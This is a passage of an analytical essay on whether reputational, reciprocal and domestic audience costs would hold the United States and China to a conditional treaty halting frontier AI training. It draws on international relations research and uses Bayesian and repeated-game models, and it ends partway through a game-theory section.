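# Would reputation, reciprocity and audience costs hold states to a superintelligence treaty?

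## What breaking a treaty means, and the AI halt in question

A conditional AI halt is an agreement between governments to stop training the most capable ("frontier") AI systems once a specified danger sign appears. The danger here is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Researchers have proposed such agreements, but no government has signed one.

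The difficult moment would come after the trigger. Suppose the United States and China have a halt in force, evaluators have found the danger sign, and both governments have announced an end to training. One of them then receives intelligence, well short of proof, that its rival is still training, perhaps in the hope of being first to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work). It would easily become suspicious, since each country sees the other as the problem, as PBS News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (September 2026). It must then decide whether to keep its own halt.

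No court or police force can make a great power keep a treaty. A common explanation of why states mostly keep treaties anyway is that they would lose too much by breaking them. These losses are usually grouped under reputation, reciprocity and audience costs.

A state suffers a reputation cost when other governments come to doubt its promises, so that later agreements are harder to get or come on worse terms. The reputation at issue is for reliability, meaning whether others expect a state to keep its agreements, given its past conduct. A reputation for resolve concerns whether a state will fight or accept losses to carry out its threats. A government can damage its reputation for reliability without damaging its reputation for resolve.

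The reciprocity cost is what a state loses when its partner stops complying in response to its breach. In an AI halt, this loss could be most of the treaty's value, since each side's gain from the treaty is the other side's restraint.

Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers at home for going back on a public commitment. Voters, party colleagues, generals or other members of the elite may inflict it.

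### Secret breach, open breach and permitted withdrawal

To renege is to fail to keep a treaty commitment. A government can do this in three ways, which have quite different consequences for it. In a secret breach, it claims to comply while it continues training, for instance in an undeclared data centre. In an open breach, it resumes training openly while the treaty still binds it. In a permitted withdrawal, it leaves as the treaty allows, gives any required notice, and resumes training once its obligations have ended. Lawyers would not call a permitted withdrawal a breach, but the practical result may be much the same for a partner who was counting on the halt to last.

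| | Reputation for reliability | Reciprocity | Audience costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret breach | None until discovery; then probably heavy, because the state has also lied | None until the partner finds out or acts on suspicion | None until the public or the elite finds out |
| Open breach | Immediate, though other governments may accept an excuse | Immediate: the partner can resume training at once | Immediate, unless the audience at home agrees with the leader's reasons |
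| Permitted withdrawal | Smaller and less certain, since the state has kept to the terms | Full: the partner can resume training too | Possible, if the leader had promised to stay in |

The suspicious government in the opening example complicates this scheme. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows one party to a two-party treaty to suspend or end it if the other commits a material breach. A government that openly resumes training may therefore be responding lawfully if its rival really is training in secret, but if the intelligence is wrong, it is openly committing the first breach. Third countries that cannot see the intelligence would struggle to tell which had happened, and the damage to the government's reputation would depend on whom they believed.

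### The basic condition

The three costs fit into one inequality. Let G be what a government expects to gain by reneging, compared with complying. Let R be the expected cost to its reputation, P the expected cost of its partner's response, and A the expected audience cost. The government complies when

G ≤ R + P + A

A state keeps the treaty as long as its gain from reneging is no greater than the three losses combined. To avoid double counting, P covers only the partner's conduct under this treaty, and R covers what happens in other dealings.

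Suppose, for illustration, that G is 6, R is 3, P is 4 and A is 2. An open breach would bring a gain of 6 and total costs of 9, so the government complies. If a secret breach has a one-half chance of discovery, and the costs arrive only on discovery, their expected total falls to 4.5 and the government gains by cheating. A real calculation would be messier, because exposure might come early enough to reduce the gain as well, and because the lie would raise R. Verification therefore matters to all three costs, because they deter a secret breach only to the extent that somebody is likely to notice it.

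A government also has less reason to comply if it suspects that its partner has already stopped, because the threat that the partner will stop then has less force. A government that puts the chance of this at 75 per cent should count only a quarter of P, which lowers the total loss from an open breach from 9 to 6, equal to the gain. If it puts the chance any higher, the gain exceeds the loss, which favours reneging. G probably rises too, because a government that keeps complying now risks falling behind.

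G is also the hardest term to estimate. It is a net figure that has to include the danger of the government's own training. Leaders who took the danger sign seriously might think that resuming would put their own country at risk, in which case G could be small or even negative. Leaders who thought that a rival's superintelligence would end their independence might put G higher than any cost on the other side. Whether leaders say they believe this is a separate question. The claim that fear of a rival makes reputation irrelevant can mean that G has become larger than R, or that R has shrunk because a government that expects to lose everything has few later dealings to protect. Either way, the inequality cannot settle the claim without evidence about how large these costs are.

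### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

One detailed proposal for such a commitment is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) set out in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The treaty would cover models trained with more than a threshold amount of compute, the number of calculations that go into training. Compute is a rough guide to how capable a model will be, and authorities can monitor the hardware that supplies it. The proposal does not specify the threshold. The main thresholds in the earlier proposals that the paper reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and the European Union's AI Act already uses 10²⁵ to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk.

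AI Safety Institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would choose and revise the threshold and decide when a risk is unacceptable. Public evaluators with partial or full access to a model's inner workings would test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development. The institutes would have to be convinced that the model posed no unacceptable risk from loss of control, other malfunctions or malicious use. If they found an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty would have to ensure that the model's development paused.

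These terms stop the development of that model but let other frontier training continue, so the treaty is narrower than the halt in the opening example, where both sides stop. A pause on one leading American model would leave Chinese developers free to work on theirs until an institute objected to those too, and the state that had to stop would lose time to its rival. A halt on all frontier training would at least apply equally to both, although the side that is behind may still resent a rule that keeps it there.

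The trigger is a judgement that can be disputed. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that model testing is an immature science, and they cite the British institute's statement that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also report that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own jurisdiction, so each side would need to accept the other's results. When they wrote, China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. A government could therefore renege in a way that is hard to classify, by pressing its own institute to find a risk acceptable, without having to hide a data centre or announce a breach.

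Under the proposal, each state would carry out the pause itself and have "ultimate responsibility" for enforcing it. An international body might conduct inspections to reduce suspicion between governments. The proposal ranks customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible ways to check compliance, followed by remote sensing of data centres and then on-site inspections. Monitoring devices in chips come last because they need more research. The treaty would ideally cover both civilian and military models, though states would presumably be least willing to open the military ones to outsiders. It would need both the United States and China as parties to be effective.

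The recommended provisions contain no penalty for a state that fails to pause a model, and no withdrawal clause. Some arms control treaties have a supreme interests clause, which lets a party leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A government that wanted to resume training might therefore have only the two kinds of breach to choose from. Scholefield and colleagues discuss incentives to join, and think trade and sharing AI's benefits are the most promising. But with no penalty in the terms, compliance after a trigger would depend heavily on R, P and A.

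### Where US-China diplomacy stands

The United States and China, the two governments whose participation matters most, have begun to talk about AI but have agreed on very little that either could break. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, President Donald Trump told reporters that he and President Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026). When asked which guardrails, he said "standard" ones. The following week, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*).

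The first session took place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At that summit the two sides formally established what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. The name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general and doesn't refer specifically to systems that surpass human ability. The Chinese government's text, which ChinaTechNews.com quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

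A government that suspected its rival of training AI models during a halt could at least use a channel of this kind to ask. But such a suspicion may not count as an incident that justifies using the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would, or what each side would tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing the channel as work in progress in November, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

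Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the summit that the United States would oppose "any form of robust regulation" that might stifle AI, though he granted that the technology had "some bad elements" (Prokerala, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Xi, by contrast, called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). Yet on the same day Trump told NBC News that he and Xi both thought guardrails were a good thing, at least at a minimal level. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to a Reuters report carried by the Danish newspaper B.T. (*Trump*, 2026), so the content of these joint guardrails has not been publicly specified so far.

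The nearest thing to a rule is an understanding about military AI. Bessent said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead over China (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The report of the meeting by the Chinese state agency Xinhua includes Xi's general appeal for human control but mentions no military agreement (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). By late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It covers the use of AI in war and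 does not limit training.

As of early December 2026, no treaty to halt AI training exists, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has committed to a danger sign that would trigger one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Because the treaty is only a proposal, evidence about whether states would keep it has to come from how governments, and the publics they answer to, have treated other promises.

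## Reputation: what other governments infer from a broken treaty

Governments cannot see how much another government values its promises, so they judge it partly by whether it has kept earlier ones. According to the standard theory of reputation, breaking a treaty makes a state seem less reliable, so it has more difficulty getting later agreements. A state that expects to want many future agreements therefore has a reason to keep a treaty that has become inconvenient. The political scientist Robert Keohane made this argument in *After Hegemony* (1984). It had become part of the dominant theory of cooperation between states by the time *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones, 2002) tried to narrow it.

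Downs and Jones separate this reputational loss (R in the inequality above) from the injured partner's retaliation for a practical reason. Publicising breaches should strengthen the effect of reputation, but it will achieve little if states comply only because they fear retaliation from a partner who would have noticed the breach anyway.

### How a state gains and loses reputation

In the legal scholar Andrew Guzman's model, observers learn something from a state's compliance only when, reputation aside, the state would have been better off breaking the treaty (*Reputation and International Law*, 2006). If Iceland and Lesotho signed a non-aggression pact, for example, both would keep it, and nobody would trust either of them more afterwards.

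A state's opportunity cost is what it gives up by complying with a treaty. Observers expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as its opportunity cost is below some level, say 10, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only below a lower level, say 4. If the opportunity cost is 7, observers expect the state with the good reputation to comply, and they will think less of it if it doesn't. They expect the state with the bad reputation to break the treaty, so it can improve its reputation by complying. If the opportunity cost is 15, they expect either state to break the treaty, so they learn nothing new when one does, and its reputation doesn't suffer.

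Guzman illustrates this with a country in civil war, whose environmental officials cannot work safely in parts of its territory. Nobody would think worse of it for missing its targets under an environmental treaty. The same reasoning would apply to an AI halt if everyone assumed that a government would resume training once it thought its rival was close to superintelligence. But in the model, observers know what the state stood to gain or lose. In an AI halt, few outsiders would know much about this, because it would depend on secret intelligence about the rival and on leaders' private views of what superintelligence could do.

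### Reliability and resolve

Some political scientists doubt that reputation matters much. The best-known sceptics, Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press, mainly question the importance of a reputation for resolve. Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) is about whether a state that backs down in one crisis gains a reputation for backing down. Press, in *Calculating Credibility*, argued that leaders facing a military threat look at the opponent's current power and interests and pay little attention to its past behaviour.

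Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) dispute this even for resolve, arguing in *Revisiting Reputation* that the sceptics' own evidence does not support their conclusion. In *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, they point out that the evidence for reputation is clearer outside military crises. States that keep their alliance commitments are more popular as partners and get better terms than states that break them, and there is also evidence that reputation matters in sovereign debt markets.

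A state that broke an AI halt would mainly risk its reputation for reliability. Downs and Jones agree with Mercer that a state can have several contradictory reputations, but they ask whether others expect it to honour its treaties, which is a broader question than whether others expect it to fight. A finding that leaders ignore an opponent's past bluffs is therefore little reason to set R at zero.

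A state's reputation for reliability and its reputation for resolve could move in opposite directions. A government that resumes training because it believes its rival has cheated may look unreliable to some observers and resolute to others. In *The rational enforcement of international law*, Thompson (2009) discusses Guzman's later book, *How International Law Works* (2008), and notes that Guzman accepts that the wish to look tough can outweigh the wish to look reliable. A leader who worried mostly about appearing weak might think reneging would improve the country's reputation.

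### Which other agreements suffer

Compliance with treaties is often good but seldom perfect, and the same state keeps some treaties much better than others. Downs and Jones note that this is puzzling if a state has a single reputation and any breach damages all its agreements. States would then hardly ever break treaties, and each state would be about equally reliable across all its treaties.

Their explanation is that the cost of complying fluctuates. A recession creates pressure for tariffs, a treaty turns out to be ambiguous, or a government finds that it lacks the staff to do what it promised. A state keeps an agreement as long as the benefits exceed the cost at the time, so the more valuable the agreement, the larger the rise in costs needed to make the state abandon it.

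Suppose a state has two arms control agreements, worth 10 and 3 to it, and the same kind of crisis makes both equally burdensome to keep. If the state breaks the agreement worth 3, other governments learn only that the burden has risen above 3, which gives them no reason to think it would break the agreement worth 10. If it breaks the agreement worth 10, the burden must have risen above 10, so they should expect it to break the other agreement as well.

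Observers should therefore revise their opinion of a violator only for agreements that face the same or similar shocks and that it values no more than the one it broke. Over time, a state acquires many reputations. When Downs and Jones wrote, the United States was behind on its dues to the United Nations but had paid its bills to NATO, and officials in each organisation planned around the American conduct that affected them. When a small Haitian force turned away American troops from Port-au-Prince, one US policy maker lamented the damage to American credibility. But Germany needed no reassurance about its own protection, because German officials would never have thought that Washington valued its commitment in Haiti as much as its commitment to Germany.

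A state would break an AI halt out of fear that a rival was about to reach superintelligence. That fear is rare and has little in common with the unemployment and import competition that usually lead governments to break trade agreements, so a trading partner could reasonably conclude that its tariff deal was as safe as before. Governments that had security agreements with the state would have more reason to worry. If it broke a halt it valued highly, they should expect the same fear to make it break commitments it valued less, such as a limit on AI in weapons or a promise to admit inspectors to data centres.

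A state that broke a halt after the danger sign would also find it hard to claim that the treaty had never mattered much. Its leaders would have signed because they thought loss of control was a grave danger, and would probably have said so in public. It also matters who the victim is. Downs and Jones argue that small states learn most from seeing a partner break its word to another state, since the partner probably values them no more than it valued the victim. If the United States or China broke a treaty with the other, most of the world's governments would be in the position of those small states.

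A state's reputations for keeping security and trade agreements may also be less separate than the tariff example suggests. Downs and Jones themselves think that security agreements are relatively "central", because a major security shock is likely to affect trade and human rights agreements too. A race to superintelligence would almost certainly disturb trade in chips, for example, and a government that had broken the halt might then have trouble persuading others that it would keep its promises on chip exports.

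Guzman accepts that a state may have a separate reputation on each issue, but denies that this makes reputation weak. If only a state's conduct on trade affects its reputation on trade, each decision about trade matters more to that reputation. The United States and China have almost no record of keeping or breaking agreements on AI, so other governments would judge them largely by the first serious one. This would encourage a government to comply if it expected to need more such agreements, but would do little to restrain one that expected to win the race to superintelligence and have no further use for them.

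### How much a breach under pressure reveals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, can show how far the circumstances of a breach might change what others conclude from it. Suppose that observers put the chance that a state is reliable at 0.70. Otherwise it is an opportunist, which keeps its word only when this suits it. In ordinary times, reliable states break a treaty of this kind 5 per cent of the time and opportunists 50 per cent. After a breach, the chance that the state is reliable is

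(0.70 × 0.05) / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.50) = 0.035 / 0.185 ≈ 0.19

Now suppose survival stakes, meaning that leaders believe that keeping the commitment could end their state's existence or independence. Even reliable states then breach 80 per cent of the time, and opportunists 95 per cent. The estimate after a breach is

(0.70 × 0.80) / (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 0.56 / 0.845 ≈ 0.66

The breach has barely changed the observers' opinion, because they expected almost any state to do the same. The formula also gives their estimate if the state complies.

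| | Reliable states breach | Opportunists breach | Estimate after a breach | Estimate after compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 5% | 50% | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Survival stakes | 80% | 95% | 0.66 | 0.90 |

A leader deciding whether to comply should compare the last two columns. Reneging instead of complying lowers the estimate by 0.63 in ordinary times and by 0.24 under survival stakes. In this example, the reputational loss from reneging shrinks by more than 60 per cent but does not disappear, partly because a state that kept its word under such pressure would earn exceptional trust.

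These breach rates are invented, and they may be too high. Together they imply that about 85 per cent of states would break a treaty when survival was at stake. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) found that states fulfilled their alliance commitments in war about 75 per cent of the time. The comparison is loose, because going to war for an ally is dangerous but does not always threaten a state's existence. If reliable states kept treaties more often than these rates assume, a breach would damage a state's reputation more than 0.66 suggests.

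The leniency also depends on observers agreeing that survival was at stake. Suppose observers believe that real emergencies are equally likely for reliable states and opportunists. If an observer put the chance of an emergency at 50 per cent before seeing the breach, its estimate falls to 0.58. If it put the chance at 20 per cent, the estimate falls to 0.44, and if it ruled out an emergency, to 0.19. After a breach of an AI halt, an ally with access to the intelligence might end up near the top of this range. The accused rival would be at the bottom if it knew that it had never cheated.

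Governments would argue about which of these views was right. Morse and Pratt (2019) describe how states that break international rules try to limit the damage by how they present their conduct, while the media, activists and other political leaders offer less flattering accounts. An opportunistic state would claim that it broke the treaty to survive just as readily as a reliable one, so the claim alone should persuade nobody. Evidence that outsiders could check, such as satellite images of an undeclared data centre, would be more persuasive.

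Rivals may be especially hard to persuade that circumstances forced a state to break a treaty. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, draws on Mercer's psychological research, according to which people tend to attribute an adversary's unwelcome acts to its character and its welcome acts to circumstances. Mercer used this tendency to explain why reputations for resolve form less readily than leaders think. The same tendency suggests that a rival will attribute a broken treaty to bad faith even when a detached observer would attribute it to an emergency.

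### Short-lived governments and indispensable partners

Brewster (2009) argues in *The limits of reputation on compliance* that governments decide whether to comply with a treaty but suffer only part of the resulting harm to the state. The argument so far has instead treated the state as a single long-lived person. A government with two years left in office may consider only the consequences in those two years. An American president may care more about the country's reputation in the first year of a term than in a re-election year, and a dictator who faces a crisis at home may hardly look ahead. Political parties last longer than leaders, but they also have to focus on winning elections.

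This seems right as far as it goes, and it means that R should be smaller than the loss to the country as a whole. It is a weaker objection to Guzman's more modest claim that reputation works at the margin, like any other influence on a decision, because a government with a short horizon would still give reputation some weight.

Brewster also argues that a new government may be able to escape its predecessor's reputation. Her example is the Bush administration's treatment of detainees at Guantanamo Bay, which many commentators thought had damaged America's reputation for keeping the Geneva Conventions. If other governments blamed the administration, its successor could repair the damage quite easily. If they blamed the American electorate, the repair would take several elections. If they blamed a constitution that gives presidents great freedom in wartime, it might take much longer. Brewster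 adds that where a reputation does belong to the state, no single government can do much to change it, so none has much reason to try.

Blandford reports Guzman's view that a new government's chance of escaping the stigma depends on the circumstances. Blandford adds that outsiders understand other countries' domestic politics poorly and will usually wait for new evidence of compliance before revising their opinion. He also notes that in several of the states Western governments find most threatening, including China, the real decision-makers have stayed much the same for long periods.

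Evidence on alliances gives Brewster's point some support, though more for dictatorships than for democracies. Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, summarise work by Leeds, Mattes and Vogel on alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. A non-democracy was nearly four times as likely to opportunistically break an existing alliance when a leader with a different base of support took power. In democracies, a comparable change had no observable effect. This gives other governments some reason to reconsider a dictatorship's reliability after a change of leader, but less reason to reconsider a democracy's.

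The most important objection for an AI halt concerns public goods, which are benefits that nobody can be prevented from enjoying. The usual penalty for a bad reputation is exclusion from later agreements, and Brewster argues that this is self-defeating when a treaty needs wide participation. If a state missed its targets under the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, shutting it out of the next climate agreement would do more harm than the original breach. The same applies to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Likewise, if China or the United States broke an AI halt, other governments would still need that country in the next agreement, because an agreement without it would leave much of the danger in place.

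In his 2008 book, as Brewster describes it, Guzman is more hopeful about public goods. Many states can impose a reputational penalty at once without giving anything up, since they need only change their minds about the violator. They can then exclude it from other kinds of cooperation. Brewster replies that this works only if a breach in one area affects trust in others. Guzman expects the effect to weaken in areas further from the breach, like ripples on a lake, but Brewster thinks even a weak effect is uncertain. For example, a Green party that came to power might break a trade agreement that restricted environmental rules, but comply with environmental treaties more faithfully than the previous government did.

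Brewster probably has the better argument about exclusion, but other governments can penalize a violator for its bad reputation without excluding it. After one broken halt, they could demand stricter terms in the next treaty, such as more intrusive inspections or a requirement that the violator shut down its hardware first.

### When the stakes are highest

Guzman's views on national security give considerable support to the idea that reputation would fail in an AI race. In the 2006 article, he writes that other considerations overwhelm the effect of law more often in national security than in trade. He had gone further in 2002, concluding in a passage that Blandford quotes that the laws of war, territorial limits and arms agreements "are unlikely to be affected by international law". According to Thompson, the 2008 book argues that a state complies when its reputational gain exceeds what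 it would otherwise gain by violating. In the terms used earlier, R must be at least G − P − A. Guzman expects the gain from violating to be largest where important security interests are involved. Thompson calls this result surprisingly pessimistic for a theory built on reputation.

Blandford thinks Guzman underestimates R by counting only the future treaties that a state loses or gets on worse terms. A state that breaks a security commitment also makes other states afraid of it. They may form alliances against it, build up their own arms, and refuse it informal help, such as votes at the United Nations, the use of bases and overflight rights. Blandford expects this strategic harm normally to be much larger than the harm from missing out on future treaties.

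The argument relies on the political scientist Stephen Walt's theory that states tend to ally against whichever country they find most threatening. A treaty gives them a shared standard for deciding which country that is. They may disagree about whether to worry when a state arms within the agreed limits, but if it exceeds limits it accepted in writing, they can all see that it has abandoned a restraint, and they find it easier to respond together.

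Blandford's evidence is historical and includes the Soviet violations of wartime agreements that helped unite the Western allies at the start of the Cold War. In such cases it is hard to tell how much other states were reacting to the breach and how much to the conduct itself, and Blandford acknowledges that arming or using force is alarming in its own right. Other countries would presumably fear a government racing towards superintelligence even without a treaty. A halt would add a clear date and a clear line, which would make it easier for them to act together.

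The suspicious government in the opening example already believes that its rival is arming against it, so it has little more to lose in that relationship by breaking the treaty. It could still lose the support of third countries, especially if they had joined the treaty and did not believe the intelligence. This could be damaging for a country that relies on others for chips, chip-making equipment or military bases. It would matter less to leaders who expected superintelligence to make such help unnecessary.

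### Measuring the price of exit and breach

Brewster complains that Guzman's theory of reputation can fit almost any outcome. When the United States raised steel tariffs in 2002 in violation of world trade law, the theory could have predicted broad damage to the country's reputation or hardly any. The extent of the damage therefore has to be measured, and the most extensive data are on states that left treaties openly.

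In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt (2023) used the United Nations' public register to compile 2,579 multilateral treaties and 74,255 ratifications between 1945 and 2010. States withdrew unilaterally only 572 times in that period. Schmidt focused on the 222 cases in which the departing state was the first to leave. For each case, he compared the treaty's remaining members with non-members that resembled them in power, type of government, trade and past cooperation with the departing state. He then counted how often, before and after the withdrawal, each country joined treaties that the departing state already belonged to.

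The remaining members and the non-members had followed similar paths before the exit. Over the seven years from the exit, the remaining members joined 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with the departing state than expected from the non-members' behaviour. The gap was 5.3 per cent after one year and 9.8 per cent after four. For a typical treaty with about 25 remaining members, Schmidt calculates 339 ratifications over seven years instead of 368. The loss is real, but it seems modest compared with what leaders would think they had at stake in a race to superintelligence.

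The non-members did not noticeably change their behaviour. Schmidt takes this as evidence against the standard theory, which predicts that all states should draw the same lesson from a public withdrawal. He thinks states react mainly when they are let down themselves. For example, when France left NATO's agreement on the status of allied forces in 1966, its allies were angry even though they had long expected it, while Western-aligned countries outside NATO stayed quiet.

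Another possible explanation for the non-members' indifference is that almost all the exits in Schmidt's data were lawful. The timing broke the treaty's own withdrawal terms in only two of the 222 cases. A state that gives notice and leaves as the rules allow has kept its word in the legal sense, so outsiders may have learned nothing about its reliability. Schmidt's figures are therefore better evidence of how permitted withdrawal affects a state's reputation than of how cheating does. States that stop complying without giving notice do not appear in the register as having left. An open or secret breach would probably do more harm to a state's reputation, though the data cannot confirm this.

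The effect was larger when a major power left, and larger again for treaties with many members. Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on human rights and the environment, whereas Downs and Jones would expect the damage to stay within one area. The damage varied little with whether the departing state had changed its leader, which counts against the idea that new governments start with a fresh reputation. However, only nine of the exits were from security treaties, and Schmidt left out treaties between two states because the register often does not show which side ended them. An AI halt with many members would resemble his cases more closely than an agreement between the United States and China alone.

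In a second study, Schmidt found that a state's withdrawal from a treaty pushed the remaining members to reform it but hindered negotiations on other treaties. If an AI halt followed this pattern, one country's departure might lead the others to tighten the halt, but make it harder for them to reach other agreements with the country that left.

Research on alliances deals more directly with actual breach, and with war and survival. In *The Costs of Reneging*, Gibler (2008) studied leaders who had been in a position to honour an alliance. Those who had violated one were less likely to form new alliances while they remained in office, and their record also affected their involvement in later disputes. In *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, Crescenzi and colleagues (2012) argue that governments consider a potential ally's past behaviour alongside more immediate concerns.

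Kimball and Alatassi doubted that the penalty was very severe. Of 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950, they found that 18 had violated one. Of these, 17 formed new alliances after 1949, compared with 31 of the 42 states that had not. A breach therefore need not leave a state without allies for good. This is consistent with Gibler's claim, which was only that violators were less likely to form alliances under the same leader. A count over half a century cannot show how long the violators had to wait for new allies or what they had to accept to get them. Powerful states may also be over-represented among the violators, since Leeds found that major powers were more likely to break their alliances. Other states want powerful allies whatever their record.

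Much of the damage to a state that breaks a treaty appears in the terms it must accept afterwards. Narang and LeVeck (2019), in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, found that unreliable states were more likely to end up in alliances with many members, where one default does less harm. States that formed a two-party alliance with an unreliable partner tended to sign additional alliances as insurance. Narang and LeVeck also cite work by Michaela Mattes, which found that when a partner has broken alliances before, states write more precise agreements, tie them to other issues and build in more military organisation. A government that broke an AI halt could likewise expect others to keep dealing with it, but on stricter terms.

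The same two researchers, LeVeck and Narang (2017), tested in *How International Reputation Matters* whether observers make allowance for circumstances, as the Bayesian example supposes. They distinguished "harder times", when many states were breaking their alliances, from "easier times", when few were. States that broke alliances in harder times were more likely to gain new allies afterwards. The paper's online appendix gives each violator an unreliability score that reflects this context. Malta and Mali each broke one alliance, but Malta scores 81 for its violation in 1987 and Mali scores 6 for its violation in 1960. Across 4,794 observations of states in particular years, this score predicted new alliances better than a count of violations. After a single violation, the chance of gaining an ally fell immediately and then recovered over about 15 years, which is longer than most leaders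 stay in office.

The result is less firm in a smaller sample that also took account of external security threats, where the effect of a state's score was indistinguishable from zero in one of three versions. "Harder times" also differ from survival stakes, because the term describes a period in which many governments default at once, whereas a government that fears for its survival may be alone in its emergency. If one country resumed AI training while everyone else kept the halt, outsiders could not excuse it on the grounds that many others were defecting too, however desperate its leaders thought their position was. They would probably be more forgiving if its rival had visibly resumed training too.

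## Reciprocity: the threat that the other side will stop complying

When a state breaks a treaty, its partner can respond by ceasing to comply as well. This is reciprocity, the term P in the inequality, and it takes place within the same agreement. It can happen much sooner than a reputational response, because third countries may take years to act on their lower opinion of the state that broke the treaty. In Guzman's theory, as Thompson describes it, the fear of tit-for-tat differs from the fear of retaliation, which means punishment. If the United States broke an AI halt, China would be reciprocating if it resumed training and retaliating if it cut off rare earth exports.

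Keohane, in *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986), uses "specific reciprocity" for exchanges of equivalent things between specified partners. A halt between two countries would be about as specific as an agreement can get, since each side gives up the same thing. The injured party can also respond alone, which avoids Brewster's problem that excluding a violator from later agreements can be self-defeating. But in a halt with many members, its response would hurt countries that had complied. If China resumed training and the United States followed, Britain and Japan would face two racing powers instead of one and might press Washington to hold back.

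### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The usual model of reciprocity is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) and Keohane's work made the repeated version of this game a standard explanation of how states cooperate without an enforcer. In the table, the first number in each cell is a government's own payoff and the second is its rival's. The payoffs come from *Discounted Repeated Games*, a set of teaching slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham.

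| | Rival keeps the halt | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| Government keeps the halt | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Government trains | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two governments play once, each should train, because training gets it 5 instead of 3 if the other complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the other trains. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying.

Repetition can change this. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight that a government gives to the next round compared with this one. It is a measure of the shadow of the future. Suppose both governments follow a rule that game theorists call "grim trigger": keep the halt as long as both sides have kept it, but if either ever trains, train forever. A government that always complies gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A government that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. It does at least as well by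 complying when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. Cheating brings an extra 2 now and costs 2 in every later round. At a discount factor of 0.5, the later losses are worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to exactly 2.

The threat must also be one that the injured party would want to carry out. Game Theory 101's *Grim Trigger in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* checks this as a separate step. The threat is credible here because a government whose rival is training gets 1 if it trains too and 0 if it holds back. It might not be credible after a danger sign, when joining in could leave both sides worse off than letting the rival train alone.

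A permanent response also deals poorly with mistakes. If each round carried a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a treaty enforced by grim trigger would have only a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten rounds. The governments could agree to a milder rule and return to compliance after two rounds of training, but the treaty would then hold only if the discount factor were at least 0.62. If the penalty were a single round of training, even a very patient government would cheat. The government in the opening example would have to choose between responding to a violation that may not have happened and weakening the threat by not responding.

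A round in this game lasts as long as a breach can go unanswered. A government that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year has a discount factor of 0.9 if a round lasts one year and 0.73 if it lasts three. Both are well above the threshold of 0.5, so ordinary impatience alone would not break the halt. Leaders who expected to lose office soon, however, might discount the future much more heavily.

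### When one round of cheating can win the race

The standard game continues whatever happens in any one round, so the victim can always respond. A race to superintelligence might not allow this. Let q be the probability that one round of cheating wins a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that the other side can no longer retaliate or catch up. Suppose the winner then gets 5 in every later round. If the cheater fails to win, both sides train and it gets 1 per round, as before. Its expected payoff in each later round is

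5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q

The government therefore complies when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ(1 + 4q)/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ(1 − q), or

δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.5

| Chance that one round wins (q) | Cheater's expected payoff in each later round | Lowest discount factor at which the halt holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.625 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.83 |
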